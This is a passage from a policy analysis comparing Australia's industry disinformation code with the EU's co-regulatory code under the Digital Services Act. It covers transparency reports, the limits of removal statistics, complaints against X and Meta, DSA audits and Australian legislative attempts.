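About two thirds of the datasets were Australian, and Redbubble had gone from none to seven in a year. ACMA (2025) called the improvement "modest", which seems fair. Only 27 of the 117 Australian datasets went back three years, and 25 of those were Microsoft's. None came from Google, Meta or TikTok. ACMA could still chart TikTok's removals from 2022 to 2024, presumably because it took each year's figure from a separate report.

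DIGI (2025) promised to consider ACMA's recommendations on reporting in its second review of the code. The fifth report, in 2026, suggests that progress has been slow. Most of the seven remaining signatories now provide a substantial proportion of Australian data, Telecompaper reported, but ACMA still found gaps in standard metrics and in how comparable the figures are.

### How well the EU reports hold up

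Reports that follow a common template can still be of little use. In April 2024, before the EU's voluntary code became part of the DSA, Reset.Tech Australia was nearly as critical of it as of the Australian code. It called the European reports "transparency theatre", finding them far too long, often unintelligible, and short of the information needed to judge the scale of the problem or the effect of what platforms did.

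TikTok's March 2026 report, which covers the first six months after that change, is still more than 240 pages long. Much of the template is empty, mostly marked "N/A", because TikTok has not subscribed to two of the three measures under Commitment 21, or to Commitment 22, which covers tools for judging whether a source is trustworthy. These entries make TikTok's choices easy to see, but nobody can compare platforms on a measure that one of them has dropped. TikTok also answered "N/A" to a yes-or-no question about its plans for the next six months under Commitments 21 and 23, both of which it has accepted.

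Some of the numbers are hard to interpret even when they are complete. About 31% of EU users who saw the "unverified" warning decided not to share the video. The warning may have worked, but some of those users would have changed their minds anyway, and the table has no comparison group of users who saw no warning.

Consistency over time is a strength of the European reports. In *TikTok's Sixth Disinformation Code Transparency Report*, Greer (2025) wrote on the company's behalf that its method had not changed since earlier reports, so readers could follow trends in 30 countries. No Australian dataset from TikTok offered a three-year trend in 2025. But keeping the same method also preserves any existing ambiguity about what a percentage means.

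Moonshot's point about verification also applies in Europe, where outsiders face many of the same limits on data access. To address this, the EU has independent auditors check the largest platforms every year, which Australia does not do.

### Why removals can't show whether disinformation fell

Meta removed 91,000 pieces of content in Australia under its misinformation rules in 2022, 9,700 in 2023 and 350 in 2024, a fall of more than 99% in two years. The figures appear to cover only harmful health misinformation, and Meta attributed the 2023 drop to changes in its policy as COVID-19 became less of a threat. The fall mostly reflects Meta enforcing a narrower rule. There may also have been less false health content to find, but the two effects can't be separated using these counts.

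The number of removals depends on how much false content there is, how much of it the platform's rules prohibit, and how much of that the platform finds. If users post 100,000 prohibited videos in one year and the platform finds 20% of them, it removes 20,000. If they post 50,000 the next year and it finds 40%, it again removes 20,000, although the problem has halved. If the platform had found 40% while the number of prohibited videos stayed at 100,000, removals would have doubled and the platform would have looked worse. Platforms report what they removed, but not how many such posts there were or how many posts there were in total. Reset.Tech Australia calls this the "denominator issue".

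The speed figures in TikTok's EU report cover only the videos that TikTok eventually removed. TikTok removed 82% of those videos before anyone viewed them, but this figure excludes false videos it never noticed, however many people watched them.

TikTok's quarterly data for Australia are an example of how little readers may learn from the counts. In 2022, 92% of its misinformation removals were for medical falsehoods. It stopped publishing that breakdown in 2023, when its total rose by more than 80%. Removals that year peaked at 10,721 videos between April and June and were lowest, at 4,919, between October and December, even though Australia held its referendum on an Indigenous Voice to Parliament in October and false claims about it were a major concern. Perhaps most of the false material came earlier, or TikTok's rules didn't cover much of it, but readers can't tell without the breakdown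 by topic.

Moonshot warned that asking platforms for removal counts might lead them to delete more content just to look active, and pointed out that YouTube had once removed videos documenting the civil war in Syria. It saw this risk in seven of the metrics, all about removals. Data on appeals would help, because a high rate of successful appeals suggests that a platform is removing too much. More data on labels and demotion, which the Australian reports mostly leave out, would also help.

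Surveys provide a rough external check on what signatories report. ACMA (2025) found that 23% of Australian adults had reported their most recent encounter with misinformation to the platform, up from 20% in 2024. Among those who knew the outcome, the share who were told that the content broke no rules fell from 52% to 30%. Both results suggest that the problem persists, although the survey relies on respondents' own judgement of what is false.

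A better measure would be prevalence, or how much of what people see on a platform is disinformation. To estimate it, someone has to check a sample of posts, including ones the platform missed. The EU's structural indicators are meant to do this. The company TrustLab carried out the first attempt, published by the Commission in September 2023, which looked at the prevalence and sources of disinformation on six platforms in Poland, Slovakia and Spain. The working group behind it said that limited time and data had kept it to a pilot. Three countries can't represent the whole EU, and a single round can't show whether disinformation is rising or falling. Under ACMA's draft framework, platforms would be asked to supply their own figures on the reach of misinformation in Australia.

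## What happens when a signatory falls short

The strongest action DIGI can take against a company that breaks the Australian code is to remove it from the list of signatories. In the EU, auditors must check every year whether very large platforms have kept their commitments, and a broken commitment can count against a platform in a European Commission investigation under the Digital Services Act (DSA). Neither code has fines of its own, and the Commission can fine a platform only for breaching the DSA.

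### How complaints work in Australia

DIGI takes complaints about material breaches of the code but not about individual posts. A complaints sub-committee decides each case, and all its members are independent of DIGI and the signatories, according to UTS (2023). ACMA cannot enforce the code and does not take complaints about misinformation.

Someone who reports a false post and disagrees with the platform's answer has nowhere else to take the complaint. In 2025 the UTS Centre for Media Transition asked DIGI to fix this by adding a procedure for reports that a platform fails to resolve the first time. It also urged DIGI to reject a proposal to treat the committee that administers the code as purely advisory. It wanted DIGI to choose the committee's public members through an open process and pay them.

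### DIGI removes X

DIGI has removed X, formerly Twitter, as a signatory. According to Information Age, X had let Australian users report political misinformation since 2021. On 26 September 2023, less than three weeks before the Voice referendum, Reset Tech Australia noticed that the option was gone. The group's *Statement on removal of X's signatory status* says it tried to contact X the next day, heard nothing, and took the matter to DIGI on 3 October.

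The complaint relied on provision 5.11 of the code, which requires signatories to let users report content that violates the platform's own policies. X had a policy against certain misleading claims during referendums, but users could no longer report posts that broke it, so the sub-committee didn't have to decide whether any post was false. iTnews' *X kicked from disinformation code for "serious breach"* reported that DIGI stressed the finding was about the missing reporting tool, not about content.

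The provision also has a weakness. Signatories choose their own policies, so X might have avoided this breach by scrapping the policy along with the tool. It would still have had to show that it was reducing the risk of harm in some way, as the code's core commitment requires, but that test is much vaguer.

X didn't respond to the complaint and pulled out of a meeting with the sub-committee. On 27 November 2023, six weeks after Australians voted in the Voice referendum, the sub-committee found a "serious breach" and DIGI withdrew X's status as a signatory.

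Removal also released X from its reporting commitments, as Brookes pointed out in *Musk shtick*. According to UTS (2024), no rules on misinformation or disinformation applied to X in Australia after that. UTS had compared the decision to "expelling a student for truancy", which seems right. Losing signatory status might worry a company that cares about its reputation with the government, but X had already stopped cooperating.

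### A complaint that failed

Reset had less success in a dispute over Meta's transparency report. Meta agreed that its next report would clarify a "potentially misleading" claim, but it wouldn't publicly correct the existing report. Reset then complained to DIGI. The sub-committee dismissed the case because Reset had "produced no convincing evidence" of false statements, according to InnovationAus' *Meta’s industry body dismisses complaint against Meta*.

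Reset Tech Australia's *Statement on our complaint against Meta* disputes this. The group said it had given Meta technical evidence and expert advice that the company's labelling system did not work as described, and a poll in which more people were misled by the claim than not. It also pointed out that DIGI depends on membership fees from social media companies.

The complaints against X and Meta probably had different results because they needed different kinds of evidence. Anyone with an account could see that X's reporting option was missing. To prove that Meta's labels didn't work as claimed, a complainant would probably need Meta's internal data, and neither DIGI nor ACMA can make a platform hand it over. The fees don't show that the sub-committee was biased, since its members are independent and it had ruled for Reset against X.

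Soon after the code came out, Derek Wilding, co-director of the UTS centre that had helped DIGI prepare it, argued in *Regulating News and Disinformation on Digital Platforms* (2021) that this arrangement "distorts the self-regulatory model" by involving a regulator so closely without a suitable remit or enforcement powers. He partly blamed the government's failure to fix known flaws in how Australia co-regulates telecommunications and broadcasting. He also compared the code with Australia's scheme to make platforms pay for news, where the government had first wanted a voluntary code but switched to legislation.

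ACMA's experience since then supports Wilding's view. In 2022 ACMA said it had an "ongoing oversight role", and it reports regularly to the government on the code. Yet an advocacy group had to bring the case against X, and an industry association's committee had to decide it.

### Twitter's exit from the EU code

Twitter left the EU code in May 2023, six months before DIGI removed it from the Australian one. Věra Jourová, then a vice-president of the Commission, replied that the company's compliance with EU law would be "scrutinised vigorously and urgently" (Böswald, 2025, *Soft Law, Hard Risks?*). As a very large platform under the DSA, Twitter still had to assess the risks its service created, reduce them and pay for an independent audit.

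X was still publishing risk assessments three years later, as the DSA requires, but such reports can be evasive. According to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026), X acknowledges in its latest one that AI makes "synthetic intimate imagery" cheaper to produce. But X mostly treats this as a problem with images made elsewhere, even though it is under investigation over images from its own chatbot, Grok.

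Reset Tech Australia noted that X refused to engage with the Australian system while participating in the DSA's transparency requirements, and argued that X cooperates with regulators in proportion to their powers. But eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, fined X more than $600,000 for failing to provide information, and X didn't pay. UTS reported in April 2024 that eSafety had then asked the Federal Court for a civil penalty, and that X had responded by applying for judicial review. eSafety's legal powers didn't bring quick compliance, although they did give it a next step, which DIGI didn't have.

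### Articles 45, 37 and 35 of the DSA

Oleart and Bouza García note in *From self to co-regulation in the EU's approach to disinformation* that the word "disinformation" appears in the DSA's recitals, which explain the law's aims, but not in its articles. Three of those articles connect the EU code to the law.

If signatories of the EU's Strengthened Code systematically fail to comply, the Commission and the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators, "may invite" them to take the necessary action. Any signatory can still withdraw. This arrangement comes from Article 45 of the Digital Services Act, which provides for voluntary codes of conduct. The signatories asked for recognition under Article 45 in October 2024, and the Commission and the Board separately endorsed the code on 13 February 2025. Hermanns (2025), in *Commission and EBDS endorse the integration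 of the Code of Practice*, adds that both asked signatories to do more work on the structural indicators and on a rapid response system for elections and crises.

Article 37 requires very large platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks whether they have met their legal duties and any commitments they made under a code of conduct. Under Article 41, their own compliance officers must also monitor those commitments.

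Article 35 of the DSA requires very large platforms and search engines to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the systemic risks they have identified, including harm to public debate and elections. One of the measures it lists is cooperation through a code of conduct. The Commission treats the disinformation code as a benchmark for whether a signatory has met this duty. Texts written before the DSA was final may use "Article 35" for the article on codes of conduct, which had that number in the draft.

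Suppose a very large platform has promised to label posts that fact-checkers rate as false, and then quietly stops. The process could go like this:

1. The auditor finds that the platform has broken its commitment and recommends a remedy.
2. The platform has one month to act on the recommendation and report back to the Commission.
3. If it does nothing, the Commission can investigate whether the platform is breaching Article 35.
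4. If the platform's measures against the risk are inadequate, the Commission can fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

The broken promise is evidence at the third step, but it isn't itself a breach of the DSA. The platform could answer that it replaced the labels with an equally effective measure. Keeping every promise isn't a complete defence, because under recital 104 taking part in a code does not in itself mean a platform complies with the DSA. A platform that never signed can also breach Article 35.

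An audit finding carries no penalty, so a platform can ignore one for some time. Scott and Jahangir report that Pornhub's auditor, FTI Consulting, has rated it non-compliant on child protection two years in a row. Pornhub again refused to introduce site-wide age checks.

### Has anyone relied on the code yet?

In November 2025 Böswald wrote that Jourová's warning had not yet had any consequences, partly because nobody had audited the codes of conduct. There was also no standard method for auditing them. The previous (2024/25) round of DSA audits had covered 23 very large platforms and search engines, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, but the disinformation code only became auditable in July 2025.

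The 2026 audits are the first since the code has been auditable for a full year. Platforms were still publishing them in early December, and it isn't yet clear whether auditors tested the code's commitments in any depth. Scott and Jahangir track four topics across the filings of 12 services: the EU's guidelines on protecting minors, age checks, generative AI and scams. The Commission has begun to issue large fines under the DSA, including €550 million against AliExpress, but that case was about illegal, unsafe and counterfeit goods. There is no clear example so far of a Commission decision based on the disinformation code.

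A good audit result may not mean much, because auditors check only the commitments a platform still accepts. Platforms cut the number of measures they accepted by 31% between 2022 and 2025, according to a Democracy Reporting International count that Böswald cites. Böswald worries that a platform could pass an audit of the remaining commitments and then use the result to defend itself.

### Is the EU code voluntary in name only?

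Böswald also questions whether codes under the DSA can "truly be called voluntary". Under recital 104, if a platform refuses the Commission's invitation to take part in a code without properly explaining why, the Commission can count the refusal against it when deciding whether it has broken the law. A platform that stays out must show that it deals with the same risks in another way. The Commission encourages the drafting of the codes, strongly influences their subjects and later judges whether platforms have done enough.

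A code can put free speech at risk because most disinformation is legal. A legislature that wanted to ban it would have to define it and defend the ban in court. A code lets industry and the Commission settle the rules informally, and a platform that fears a fine may remove lawful posts. Böswald warns that platforms could remove too much or too little if codes become binding in practice.

Signatories can still leave the EU code or drop commitments, so calling it "voluntary in name only" is an overstatement, though the concern about over-removal is reasonable. X left the code altogether, and other large platforms dropped commitments just before auditors could check them. These platforms may have to explain their decisions under Article 35 of the Digital Services Act, but the Commission has not made them reverse these decisions.

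Oleart and Bouza García make almost the opposite objection, that co-regulation was too lenient with the platforms. They traced EU policy from 2018 to 2025 through eight public consultations, records of meetings with the Commission and 45 interviews. They argue that, by joining expert groups and drafting the code early, platforms became partners the Commission thought it needed. They call this "preemptive cooperation" and say it sidelined proposals that would have challenged the platforms' advertising business or treated them as media companies with editorial responsibility. In their view, the DSA was the platforms' second-best option.

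Google's response to the 2020 consultation on the DSA fits this account. Google wanted rules for removing illegal content and EU-level co-regulation for content that is harmful but legal, and it complained about differing national laws. Meta stayed out of the public consultations but met the Commission often. It is harder to show that the stronger alternatives would have passed if the platforms had been less helpful, because freedom of expression was a serious obstacle to stricter rules whatever the platforms did. Several platforms also gave up commitments as soon as audits approached, which is odd if co-regulation suited them so well.

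### The Australian bill of 2024

The Australian government tried to move in the same direction with a misinformation bill that would have given ACMA powers over industry codes and let it make platforms keep records about misinformation on their services. In November 2024 the communications minister, Michelle Rowland, abandoned the bill because there was "no pathway" through the Senate, the broadcaster SBS reported.

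Critics feared that the bill would restrict free speech. Sarah Henderson, the opposition's communications spokesperson, later said it had shown the danger of giving governments a role in deciding what Australians can see and hear. The bill would have given ACMA a less direct role, supervising platforms' policies and processes. In a 2023 UTS article on an earlier version, Michael Davis, a research fellow at the UTS centre, found no rules about what platforms could or couldn't remove. He thought the free-speech concerns were sometimes overstated but "not without foundation".

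Davis objected that the bill used a single definition for both what platforms had to account for and what ACMA had power over, so every exemption that limited ACMA also reduced what platforms had to account for. Rowland had said that exempting government information would stop platforms from removing disaster alerts. Davis answered, much as on the code's exclusion of news, that platforms could still remove the alerts without having to explain why.

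Davis proposed a broad code that would make platforms answer for all their decisions, while ACMA would check only that they had proper systems. For example, a code might require platforms to keep emergency information online. If a platform took down a flood warning, an independent body would handle the complaint, and ACMA would step in only if the platform kept removing such warnings. This would address much of the concern about a regulator judging what is true, although a platform might still remove too much if it thought that would please ACMA.

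Some academics thought the bill was too weak. Daniel Angus, a professor at Queensland University of Technology, objected to it keeping the distinction between misinformation and disinformation, because intent is very hard to prove and the effect on readers is usually the same. The bill also left out mainstream media, which he considered a serious gap because outlets such as Sky News help to spread misinformation.

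### Does the Digital Duty of Care cover misinformation?

Australia's Parliament passed a different law on online harm, the Digital Duty of Care Act, on 25 November 2026. It resembles the DSA in structure. Online services must make a yearly assessment of the risks they create and act to reduce them, and the eSafety Commissioner can take them to court if they don't.

The law is not meant to cover misinformation. The communications minister, Anika Wells, said "No, this isn't about misinformation" when an interviewer asked in September whether the bill included political misinformation, according to an Australian Government transcript. She added that people's "right to be wrong on the internet" would remain. The wording may have changed before the final vote, but Smalley (2026), in *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms*, describes the Act similarly,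 with duties on threats of violence, pornography, suicide and eating disorders.

False content could still come under the law for other reasons. The Australian Government's September draft, the *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), treats material as seriously harmful if, for instance, it encourages self-harm or incites a crime. A rumour that urges people to attack a mosque would therefore qualify whether or not it was true, but a false claim about how to vote probably would not.

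The draft also lets the minister add new kinds of seriously harmful material after taking advice from the eSafety Commissioner. Henderson criticised this power, and in principle a future minister could try to use it against some kinds of misinformation. But Parliament could overturn the decision, and a minister would have good reason not to try after the 2024 bill failed.

### Would the EU model work in Australia?

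Wilding returned to the subject in a November 2025 conference talk, based on interviews with people involved in the EU process. *Learning from the Operation of the EU Digital Service Act's Co-Regulation Model* (Bruns, 2025) summarises the talk. Wilding thought co-regulation could be useful in Australia because it deals with platforms' systems as a whole. It had also brought back civil society groups that had lost faith in self-regulation. But Wilding found the EU code's wording imprecise and its performance indicators too complicated. The negotiations were very complex, and the code still relied heavily on the industry's own terms and ways of thinking.

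Vague commitments matter more once auditors are involved. An auditor can check fairly easily whether a platform has a reporting tool, but the two may disagree about whether the platform has kept a vague promise. Australia would do better to start with a few commitments that an outsider can test.

Reset Tech Australia would probably still object, because industry would write the rules. In a 2023 submission, it argued that industry drafting leads to sub-standard protection even under co-regulation. The EU partly makes up for this through the Commission, which Wilding described as an active regulator with its own agenda and the power to bring everyone into negotiations. ACMA lacks that power and has been pressing DIGI for a stronger code since 2020, so an Australian version would have to give ACMA a real say in the drafting and the power to issue fines.
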